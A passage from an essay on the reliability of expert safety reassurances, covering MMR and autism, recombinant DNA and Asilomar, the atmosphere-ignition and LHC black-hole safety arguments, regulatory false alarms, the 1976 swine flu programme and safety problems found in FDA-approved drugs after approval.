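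Critics also point to a 2004 CDC study. In 2014 one of its authors, William Thompson, said that he and his colleagues had left out a statistically significant result, a higher risk of autism among African American boys who received MMR before the age of three. The CDC's explanation was that autistic children in Georgia needed their vaccinations to attend special preschools, so autism led to vaccination rather than the reverse. That is plausible, and the later studies did not find a similar pattern, but the researchers should still have published the result so that readers could judge it.

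Funding is also a fair concern. The Danish health ministry, which recommends MMR, helped pay for the 2019 study, as did the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. A shared interest could explain the agreement, as in Miller's imaginary tobacco research. But the interest here is weaker, since Novo Nordisk is known for diabetes drugs, not MMR, and the Japanese researchers were studying a vaccine their government had already abandoned. A funder would also have found it hard to arrange the same result from Danish registers, American insurance claims and an Irish laboratory that had previously reported the opposite.

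The American system for reporting side effects relies on doctors and parents to send in reports, so some critics doubt that officials would notice harm. The system does miss many cases, but in 1999 its reports led the United States to stop using a new rotavirus vaccine, which blocked the bowel in roughly one baby in 10,000. An effect on autism is harder to detect this way because autism is common and appears gradually, so researchers needed comparison groups instead.

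### Policy in 2026

The government has kept changing its position. In January 2026 the health department cut its list of diseases that every child should be vaccinated against from 17 to 11, but a federal judge temporarily blocked the change. In July the CDC revised its autism page. Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor who had objected to the page, then agreed to support the nominee to run the agency, although the page still said the claim that vaccines do not cause autism was not evidence-based (Funk, 2026, *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*).

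On 10 August President Trump signed the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026). The order still recommends protection against measles, mumps and rubella for every child, but in three separate injections once these are available. None is licensed in the United States, and companies would first have to run clinical trials, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to split up MMR vaccine* (2026). Trump said that MMR could be "quite lethal" and that separate injections were safer.

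KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* found no evidence for the claim about separate injections. It notes that no European country recommends them over the combined vaccine, and that outbreaks of the three diseases increased in Japan after it gave up MMR. By August, 29 states and the District of Columbia had moved to set at least some of their vaccine policy without following federal advice, so American parents might hear different official positions from Washington and their state.

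The federal change came at a bad time. The United States had recorded more than 5,400 measles cases in 2026 by mid-November, according to the Vaccine Integrity Project's *As measles spreads and holiday travel approaches*. CIDRAP's *Almost 1 in 4 Americans believe misinformation about cause of autism* reports that 27 per cent of 30,288 American adults surveyed blamed childhood vaccines for autism. A single survey cannot show whether the government's new position persuaded any of them.

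Kennedy had promised to identify what was causing the rise in autism. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that after more than a year his team had missed its deadline and produced no evidence against vaccines. Kennedy, the health secretary, wants to find a link between vaccines and autism and has millions of dollars to spend looking for one, so he would be more likely to produce evidence if the link were real. His failure so far adds only a little evidence against a link, because the project is secret and outsiders do not know what his team has tested.

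## Recombinant DNA and particle colliders

The British officials who called MMR safe were judging a vaccine that other people had developed, but biologists in the 1970s and physicists in the 2000s had to judge recombinant DNA and collider experiments they wanted to carry out themselves. The biologists and physicists both decided the work could go ahead, and no disaster followed. The biologists could test some of their fears on mice, but the physicists had to rely on argument because the disaster in question was the destruction of Earth.

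### The moratorium of 1974

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA made by joining genes from different organisms. Researchers use an enzyme to cut open a *plasmid*, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and then add a piece of DNA from another species. They put the plasmid back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene every time it divides.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One of his students described the plan at a summer course, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Pollack feared that genes from a tumour virus would end up in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Nobody knew whether SV40 caused cancer in people, although many had already received it in contaminated polio vaccine.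 Berg consulted other scientists and put off the experiment.

Three years later Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to hold off from two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind gave plasmids genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the other joined the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had pioneered the plasmid method and had a lot to lose from a delay. Biologists disagreed about the moratorium but kept to it.

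These scientists made their later reassurance more credible by calling some of their own work dangerous. The British government later made its own reassurance more credible in the same way, by withdrawing two brands of the MMR vaccine.

### Asilomar and the first guidelines

In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They recommended restarting most of the experiments, with precautions that matched the suspected danger, and not doing the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976.

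In *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, Talbot describes two kinds of barrier. Physical containment had four levels. The lowest was an ordinary hospital laboratory, and at the highest, scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. Biological containment meant using bacteria that would struggle to survive if they escaped. Most researchers used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Riskier work required versions that sunlight or bile would kill, or that depended on nutrients seldom found outside the laboratory.

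The scientists had almost no data on the risk. Berg said in 2015 that the members of his committee had believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that nobody could say the risk was zero. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes this remark and one from 2007, in which he said they had overestimated the risks but had been sensible to be careful. If Berg remembered correctly, the committee expressed more concern in public than its members felt, unlike the IMF before 2008, which expressed less concern in its publications than many of its staff felt.

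At an earlier meeting at Asilomar, in 1973, the biologist Francis Black of Yale complained that safety precautions would use up research money and delay progress against cancer. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes him as saying, "It behooves us to accept some risk."

### The tests that changed minds

K-12 turned out to survive poorly in the gut. In 1975 two British researchers reported that it disappeared within days after volunteers swallowed it. In June 1977 infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and reached a consensus that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ.

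Two participants, Bruce Levin and Richard Goldstein, complained to the NIH that this was only part of what the meeting had discussed. K-12 might still pass its new genes to hardier bacteria that did live in the gut. Reassurance about K-12 did not cover those bacteria, much as the Southwood Working Party's evidence about scrapie did not cover BSE.

The NIH then arranged a direct test of the kind of risk Pollack feared. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in young rodents. Working at the highest level of containment, they put the virus's complete DNA into K-12, then fed the live bacteria to mice or injected them. A mouse that catches polyoma makes antibodies to it, so the researchers could detect an infection even if the mouse looked well. In 1979 they reported that the bacteria had not infected the mice. Because polyoma infects mice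 very easily, the experiment had high statistical power.

The team got a less reassuring result when it put polyoma DNA into a virus that infects bacteria. When that virus carried two linked copies of the DNA, injecting it infected some mice, though far less readily than polyoma itself. Two critics, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon, argued that the team had therefore found a new route of infection. They were right, but the engineered virus was much less dangerous than natural polyoma, which biologists already handled on open benches. The experiments also provided little evidence about other worries, such as bacteria that made a toxin or a hormone.

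Basic research gave another reason to worry less. Biologists used recombinant DNA to discover that animal genes contain stretches that the cell has to cut out before it can make a protein. Bacteria cannot cut them out, so an animal gene copied straight into a bacterium will usually not work there.

In December 1978, the NIH relaxed its rules by lowering the required containment for most experiments and exempting the safest. After that it revised the rules about every three months, usually to relax them further. By 1983, Talbot reports, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm. If each of a million clones had had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a visible outbreak, about ten outbreaks would have been expected, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 1 in 22,000. But the record could not rule out a chance of 1 in 100 million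 per clone, and it provided little evidence about the most dangerous experiments, which the rules had restricted.

### Judges in their own case

Many critics objected more to the biologists making the decision than to the decision itself. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared the Asilomar participants to arsonists who had formed their own fire brigade. In an open letter to the meeting, the activist group Science for the People said that leaving regulation to molecular biologists was like asking the tobacco industry to limit cigarettes.

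The comparison with tobacco, which resembles Miller's example of research on passive smoking, fits only partly. Biologists wanted grants and discoveries, which gave them a reason to play down the risk. But they would have been the first to catch any disease they created, and they had started the argument by stopping their own work.

The critics had some effect on who made the decisions. The NIH's advisory committee began with 14 members, all scientists. In 1976 it asked for two lay members, and in 1978 the NIH expanded it to 25 members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Universities also had to appoint two outsiders to each local safety committee.

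In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further. It halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked a board of residents to study whether to allow them. The board's members, who included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil, knew nothing about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules, with a few extra restrictions.

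The residents had no careers in biology to protect and could easily have said no, so their agreement is some evidence that the scientists had not simply argued for what they wanted. It is weak evidence about the biology, because the board had to learn the biology from scientists. Much of this history comes from Talbot and Fredrickson, who were not neutral either, since Talbot worked at the NIH and Fredrickson was the director who issued the guidelines.

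### Setting fire to the air

Physicists had faced a more extreme question in 1942, when Edward Teller, who was working on the atomic bomb, asked whether its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which could heat the surrounding air until it fused too, and the reaction might spread around the world.

Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theoretical division, soon concluded that this would not happen. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a 1946 report, a year after the first test. A nuclear fire can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot gas loses it. Very hot gas loses energy quickly as radiation, most of which escapes from the burning region. The three physicists deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacted far more readily than seemed plausible, and still found that the gas would lose energy faster than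 fusion released it at every temperature. The margin was smallest at about 100 billion degrees, where the loss was 1.6 times the gain. No bomb under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature.

The margin of 1.6 already allowed for the exaggerated reaction rate, so it was less thin than it sounds. Even so, the report recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

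Accounts differ on how the project's leaders saw the risk. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Arthur Compton, one of the senior physicists, had told her he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Bethe denied in 1976 that any such figure had existed and called ignition "simply impossible". As AI Impacts points out, a three-in-a-million risk to the 2.3 billion people then alive is about 7,000 expected deaths. Only a few scientists and officials knew that anyone had considered the question.

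Compton and Bethe may have been answering different questions. If the calculation was right, ignition was impossible, as Bethe said. But the calculation might have contained a mistake, and a person could reasonably assign a small probability to that.

Physicists had recently been too sure about a similar question. In *Don't Worry*, Anders Sandberg describes a 1940 *Scientific American* article reporting that most scientists thought a chain reaction in uranium would die out, because it had done so in a French experiment. Less than three years later, a team in Chicago arranged uranium and graphite so that the reaction kept going. The French experiment was sound, but its result did not cover other conditions that engineers could create. The wartime calculation about the air was better in this respect because it covered every temperature.

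### The argument from cosmic rays

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre ring at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It collides two beams of protons travelling in opposite directions at almost the speed of light. Before it started, some people feared that a collision would create a microscopic black hole that would gradually swallow Earth.

In 1999 a safety report for a smaller collider on Long Island called an accelerator powerful enough to make dangerous black holes "a pipe dream". Two years later, other physicists showed that if space had hidden extra dimensions, the LHC might make a black hole every second. CERN's safety report of 2003 said that these would evaporate at once by emitting *Hawking radiation*, as Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974. But nobody had observed this radiation, and in 2004 two respected physicists called it an open question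 whether real black holes emitted it.

CERN therefore asked for another review. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) still expected black holes to evaporate, but they also used an argument that did not depend on evaporation. It starts from the fact that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with Earth for billions of years.

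1. The LHC was designed to produce collisions of 14 TeV (trillion electronvolts). A cosmic-ray proton that hits a stationary one must carry much more energy to match this, about 100,000 TeV, because most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forwards.
2. Detectors show how often such cosmic rays arrive. Across the whole of Earth, the rate is about 250,000 a second.
3. Over 4.5 billion years, that makes more than 3 × 10²² collisions. The LHC's two largest experiments expected about 2 × 10¹⁷ between them over their lifetime, so nature has already run the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth.
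4. The Sun has 10,000 times Earth's surface area and has undergone about a billion such programmes. All the stars in the visible universe together have undergone about 10³¹.
5. If these collisions produced something that destroyed planets or stars, astronomers should see the results, and they do not.

### Why Earth's survival is not enough

Even taken at face value, 100,000 safe repetitions are too few to show that the risk is small. If each LHC programme had a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying Earth, the planet would still have a 37 per cent chance of surviving all 100,000. That risk from a single programme would amount to 65,000 expected deaths among the 6.5 billion people alive at the time.

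The comparison is also imperfect because the two kinds of collision create particles that move at different speeds. A cosmic ray strikes a stationary particle, so anything the collision creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light, and a black hole might pass straight through Earth. In the LHC, two protons meet head-on and their motion largely cancels out, so a black hole could be slow enough for Earth's gravity to hold it.

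Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, worked out when this gap mattered. A black hole with an electric charge would interact strongly with ordinary matter, so Earth would stop the lighter ones and the Sun would stop the heavier ones. Both have survived, which is good evidence that charged black holes are harmless. But an uncharged black hole would affect matter only through its gravity, which is extremely weak for something so small. It might hit only about one particle while crossing Earth, and even the Sun would not reliably stop it.

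Earth's survival is also weak evidence that particle collisions are safe, because nobody can observe that their own planet has been destroyed. Even if collisions often destroyed planets, everyone able to discuss the question would live on a planet that had survived. In 2005, when the Long Island collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that its safety case had overlooked this.

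### Why dense stars matter

Giddings and Mangano needed objects that would stop an uncharged black hole. They used *white dwarfs*, burnt-out stars that pack roughly the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of Earth, and *neutron stars*, which are far denser.

They first calculated how fast a trapped black hole would grow inside Earth, choosing the fastest plausible rate whenever they were unsure. The result depends on how many dimensions space and time have in total. With eight or more, the black hole would take around 100 billion years to become dangerous, long after the Sun had died. With seven, it would take at least six billion years. With five or six, it might take only tens or hundreds of thousands of years, so those cases needed another argument.

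They assumed the opposite for the stars, choosing the slowest plausible growth. In the worrying cases, cosmic rays would create many black holes in a white dwarf. The star would trap them, and they would consume it. With five dimensions, no white dwarf as heavy as the Sun should last more than a few thousand years. Astronomers know of such stars more than a billion years old, so either collisions do not make these black holes or the black holes do not grow this way.

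Some white dwarfs are too light to stop a black hole, and others have strong magnetic fields that would reduce a cosmic ray's energy before it reached the star. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, counts eight known white dwarfs with the right mass, age and magnetic field. Neutron stars have even stronger fields, but many orbit a companion star. Cosmic rays could hit the companion and create uncharged black holes there, and some of those would fly into the neutron star unaffected by its field.

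Tegmark and Bostrom's problem doesn't apply to the white dwarfs. People on Earth could notice if white dwarfs kept disappearing, so the white dwarfs' survival is real evidence.

### Who checked the argument

Johnson, a law professor, is not convinced by how CERN reached its conclusion. He complains that physicists presented each safety argument as certain, then replaced it when someone found a weakness. His criticism is fair for the 1999 claim, but the 2008 review kept the earlier argument and added a stronger one.

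His complaint about the wording is harder to answer. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ellis and colleagues, relying on that work, wrote of "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then said the evidence excluded any possibility of danger. Nobody had found new evidence in between, but the wording became more confident as it moved up the organisation. The wording of the Southwood report also became more confident when British ministers summarised it.

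The people who agreed were not very independent either. Michelangelo Mangano of CERN co-wrote both the research paper and the review that relied on it. Half the world's particle physicists used the laboratory. They also remembered 1993, when the US Congress cancelled a larger collider in Texas after physicists had quarrelled about it in public. They would probably have called the LHC safe even if the argument had been somewhat weaker. But unlike tobacco companies, they could not expect to profit from being wrong, because a disaster would have killed them too.

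They had also published their calculations, so outsiders could look for mistakes. Within weeks, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that under another model of black holes, the white dwarfs might survive while Earth did not. Giddings and Mangano replied that he had used a formula inconsistently. The two physicists who had devised the model, Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, later joined a colleague in arguing that the black holes it described posed no danger. Plaga also objected that black holes smaller than Giddings and Mangano had assumed might pass through a white dwarf. Johnson found no reply to that objection. Judges dismissed the lawsuits on jurisdictional grounds, so no court settled the matter.

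### The chance that the argument is wrong

CERN's physicists published no figure for the chance of disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), however, Mangano spoke at a conference in Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. A calculation gives the probability of disaster if the calculation is right. An outsider needs the probability of disaster overall, which must include the possibility of a mistake:

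P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts a risk at 1 in a billion, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is 1 in 10,000. The possibility that the argument is wrong contributes 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 10 million, to the total risk. The possibility that it is right adds only about 1 in a billion, so the total is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the stated risk.

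| Stated risk | Chance the argument is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 900 million |

Making the stated risk smaller hardly changes the total once the second term is the larger one. The total can't fall below the second term, which is the chance that the argument for a low risk is flawed, multiplied by the risk if it is. This minimum can be much lower than the chance of a flaw alone, which people sometimes give as the limit.

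Ord and colleagues give several reasons to think that 1 in 1,000 is not too high an estimate of the chance of error. One analysis estimated that medical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of their papers if they all faced the scrutiny that leading journals do. Hospital staff get 1 or 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. One safety argument for the Long Island collider took about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to 0.3 per cent. In 1954, bomb physicists overlooked what one form of lithium would do, and a test in the Pacific exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted.

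The risk if the argument is wrong is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that its safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk if the argument is flawed would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they think it too bold to assume this without further argument.

That seems too pessimistic, because an error in a safety argument usually does not mean the danger is real. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw they had found, they still put the risk from colliders at less than 1 in a trillion a year. Even if Giddings and Mangano had made a mistake about white dwarfs, the LHC would have been dangerous only if space had extra dimensions of the right kind and black holes neither evaporated nor kept their charge. A figure well below 0.15 per cent looks reasonable,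 though nobody can calculate it.

Small probabilities still matter when everyone is at risk. The physicist Adrian Kent criticised a limit, published as "safe and stringent", of 2 in 100 million on the probability of catastrophe from ten years of running the Long Island collider. He calculated that this limit allowed for 120 expected deaths, and argued that nobody would permit an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He wanted experts with no stake in such experiments to help set acceptable limits on risk well in advance.

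### Several arguments instead of one

Ord and colleagues themselves give the best reply to their argument, which is that a second safety argument can still hold if the first fails. They credit Giddings and Mangano with three: black holes should evaporate; if they did not, they should keep their charge and so stop inside Earth and the Sun; and if they did neither, white dwarfs and neutron stars show that they are harmless. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a billion. If the risk of disaster were then 1 in 10,000, the total risk would be 1 in 10 trillion.

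But the same few physicists assembled all three, using much of the same theory. If there is even a 1 in 100,000 chance that a shared mistake invalidates all three, the total rises to 1 in a billion. This is the same problem as with the judges who may have copied one another.

The overlap between the arguments helps in one case. A black hole would lose its charge through a quantum process very similar to the one that should make it evaporate. If physicists are wrong about evaporation, they are probably wrong about the loss of charge too. Black holes would then keep their charge, and Earth and the Sun would have stopped them. The third argument shares less with the other two because it rests on observations of stars.

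### How much survival adds

The LHC produced its first collisions in November 2009, and its experiments have found no sign of microscopic black holes. In a talk before the LHC opened, John Ellis, who co-wrote the safety review, said that the way to end the argument was to get the machine working, and that within weeks everyone would know the review had been right.

They could not have known so soon, because the danger, like BSE, might have a long latency. One critic, Otto Rössler, calculated that a black hole might take about five years to destroy Earth, and in Giddings and Mangano's own worst cases it would take far longer.

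Even if the disaster would have been immediate, survival could be strong evidence only against large risks. One safe run would double the odds that the collider was safe rather than having a one in two chance of causing disaster. But survival is almost certain whether the risk is 1 in 10 million or 1 in a billion, so the likelihood ratio between those two figures is about 1.0000001. It would take about seven million safe runs to favour the lower figure by two to one. Past success misled Shuttle managers about a risk of around 1 in 100, and it is far less informative about risks this small.

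Ord and colleagues suggest looking for smaller accidents that the same theory would predict, since these happen more often and people survive to report them. Biologists could do that with recombinant DNA, because a dangerous clone would probably have made a laboratory worker ill before it started an epidemic. No smaller accident would have come before a black hole swallowed Earth, so physicists had to look for the damage in distant stars.

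## Larger samples: regulation, drug approvals, climate projections and forecasts

Cases such as BSE and Challenger cannot show how often reassurances turn out to be wrong. Researchers have compiled longer records of regulation, new drugs, climate projections and forecasts of catastrophe. Few are as complete as the recession record, which covers uneventful years as well as bad ones, and the conclusions we can draw from each depend on how its entries were chosen.

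### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of cases in which authorities had ignored early warnings. Its editors also asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, but received none they thought suitable. The sequel included a chapter by Hansen and Tickner, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, for which they searched for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

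They accepted a case only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk was not real. Four cases met these criteria. They took the phrase "high confidence" from a scale climate scientists use, where it means a probability of 67 to 95 per cent.

| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain; passive smoking and lung cancer |
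| Unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones; breast implants |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR and autism; coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power; hair dyes |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which prevent botulism |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976; saccharin; food irradiation; corn blight |

The swine flu programme caused deaths, but the other three false alarms did fairly little harm. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. The FDA approved no new uses of radiation to kill germs in food from the late 1960s until the early 1980s, although reviewers later judged irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a blight to be as destructive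 as it had been the year before.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976 a new strain of influenza made 12 soldiers ill at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919, and scientists had several reasons to expect it back the following winter. New strains typically caused a few cases late in one flu season and widespread illness the next. According to one theory, major epidemics came every 11 years, and according to another, dangerous strains came back after 60 or 70 years. Every known new strain had caused a major epidemic.

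These reasons were weaker than they sounded. The 11-year theory was based on three epidemics, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and predicted the next one in 1979. Doctors would also have been unlikely to notice a new strain that infected a few people and then died out, so the strains they knew about were mostly those that had caused epidemics. This is another case of selection on outcome.

In March most of the CDC's vaccine advisers favoured vaccinating the whole country. One suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus reappeared. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this idea. By some accounts the CDC's director, David Sencer, discussed it with a few members during a break and decided that distributing the vaccine would take too long. His worry was reasonable, because in the 1957 pandemic only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the disease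 was widespread.

President Gerald Ford then called in the country's leading influenza experts, who voted unanimously to go ahead. Many of them thought the meeting was a formality because Ford seemed to have made up his mind. Congress provided $135 million with little debate. The experts might have voted the same way even if some had doubts, so an outsider should have discounted their unanimous alarm, just as she would discount unanimous reassurance.

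Some evidence soon suggested that the virus was mild. British researchers gave it to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. Monkeys also became only mildly ill. But six volunteers were too few to show that the virus was harmless. If it killed 2 per cent of the people it infected, there would still be an 89 per cent chance that all six would survive.

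About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine when the CDC suspended the programme in December. By then, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis, and six patients had died. The disease affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

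This is the clearest official false alarm on the list, because the government planned to vaccinate 200 million people against an epidemic that never came. The decision may still have been reasonable, just as a low estimate of risk may have been right even if an accident follows. At the higher rate, vaccinating everyone would have caused about 2,000 cases of the syndrome and perhaps 110 deaths. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans. If the vaccine could have halved such a toll, vaccinating everyone would, on average, have saved more lives than it took as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.7 per cent. Hansen and Tickner also doubt that the decision was wrong on the evidence of the time, though they think officials should have discussed the dissenting opinions first.

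### Why four in 88 is not an error rate

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. They may be right, but their list of false alarms cannot show it. The list consists of alarms that somebody complained about, while the agency's editors selected their cases specifically because they were missed dangers. Neither collection includes the many risks that officials correctly called small and people then forgot.

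In the first section's example of a thousand invented hazards, decision-makers called 895 small and 105 serious. The failure rate of reassurance depends on the 895, but a list like this is missing most of them because most of its alarms come from the 105.

Even an outsider who knew exactly how many false alarms decision-makers had raised would learn little about how much to trust their reassurances. In the invented example, the likelihood ratio was 2.4. It would rise only to 2.5 if decision-makers stopped raising false alarms altogether, but it would double if they instead halved the share of large risks that they missed. Decision-makers could also avoid false alarms by demanding very strong evidence before they act, but then they would miss more of the large risks.

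The figure of four also depends heavily on the definition of a false alarm. If half of the 32 unresolved risks are harmless, there could be 20 false alarms instead of four. Many harmless things may never be resolved, because it is so hard to prove that something does no harm. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

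The definition also leaves out alarms that regulators rejected, which makes sense in a study of over-regulation. Official reassurance was correct in some of these cases, such as when health agencies said that the MMR vaccine was safe, but not in others, such as the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and a few of their verdicts are doubtful. They list BSE as unresolved, although most scientists had long agreed that it caused vCJD, and monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the FDA regards it as safe. They also write that people suspected the preservative thimerosal in the MMR vaccine, which has never contained any. A few mistakes in a survey of 88 subjects do not alter the finding that clear examples were scarce even in books written to expose them.

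The list is more useful as a record of the critics' own reassurances. Critics had called the danger small or imaginary in all 88 cases, and it was real in at least 28. Their judgments were not independent, since Lieberman and Kwon's 1998 publication was a source for 28 of the cases and a 2001 book by Milloy for another 14. Some companies had also recruited scientists in advance to dismiss any risk from their products, whether or not it was real. An outsider should therefore be wary when someone calls an alarm false, but the critics' record is weak evidence about reassurance from regulators.

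### New drugs after approval

Drug regulators keep a better record of their judgements. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 (PCOM Library, *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*). The researchers chose the drugs by date of approval, so the sample includes those that caused no trouble. Follow-up ran until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years.

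Researchers found new safety problems with 71 of the FDA-approved drugs they studied, or 32 per cent. The FDA issued 61 boxed warnings, its most prominent kind, and 59 other safety announcements. Only three drugs, or 1.4 per cent, left the market for safety reasons. The FDA's record looks excellent if judged by withdrawals but poor if judged by all new safety problems.

When the FDA approves a drug, it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, not that the risks are small or all known. Withdrawals are a better test of that judgement than newly discovered dangers, because a doctor may reasonably keep prescribing a drug after learning of a new danger. The 32 per cent figure is more useful to a patient who takes approval to mean that no serious side effects remain to be discovered.

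The FDA could not have known about many of those side effects. According to KQED's *Nearly a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs Had Safety Problems*, most of the main trials behind drug approvals involved fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no cases. The drug would harm about 100 of the first million patients to take it.

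The count of warnings also includes both minor and grave problems. Caleb Alexander, a drug safety specialist at Johns Hopkins University who did not work on the study, told KQED that the next step should be to find out whether the FDA could have spotted the most serious ones sooner. Downing said the study could not show whether regulators were finding the "right number" of problems, as Brennan (2017) reports in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs*. More warnings could mean that the FDA approved worse drugs or that it watched them more carefully.

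Withdrawals are also an imperfect measure. OxyContin stayed on sale throughout the opioid epidemic, so its approval would count as sound by this measure. One of the three withdrawn drugs, the bowel medicine Zelnorm, may have been safer than regulators feared. It left the market in 2007 over a possible link to heart problems. Later studies found no such link, and it returned in 2019 for women under 65 with no history of heart attack, stroke or similar events, according to *Tegaserod for Irritable Bowel Syndrome With Constipation in Women Younger Than 65*.

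It is also not always clear why a drug left the market. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) identified 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026. The FDA withdrew 78, and manufacturers discontinued the other 88. Some manufacturers had safety worries, some were losing money, and many gave no exact reason. The maker of the anaesthetic thiopental stopped selling it because American prisons were using it in executions.

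Three withdrawals are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3 to 4 per cent. *How safe are new drugs* (Lexchin 2014) found that 22 (4.2 per cent) of the 528 drugs Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 were later withdrawn. It cites rates of 2.9 per cent for an earlier group of American drugs and 5.5 per cent for a European one. Regulators differ in how readily they act, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean that more dangerous drugs were approved.

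Half of the Canadian withdrawals came more than three and a half years after approval. The hormone calcitonin was withdrawn after 21 years. The painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) was the tenth most prescribed drug in Canada the year before it was withdrawn over heart problems. The United States approved it in 1999, slightly too early for it to be included in Downing's sample. A percentage of drugs also counts Vioxx the same as a drug that hardly anyone took.

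How the FDA reached its decision gives a patient some evidence about a drug's risk. Downing and colleagues found that later safety problems were about twice as frequent for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and nearly twice as frequent for drugs approved close to the agency's deadline. Haste may have led to mistakes, or the hardest decisions may have taken the longest. Drugs approved in under 200 days had less than half as many problems as the others, so speed alone was not a bad sign. The researchers suspect that the evidence for some of those drugs was unusually clear.

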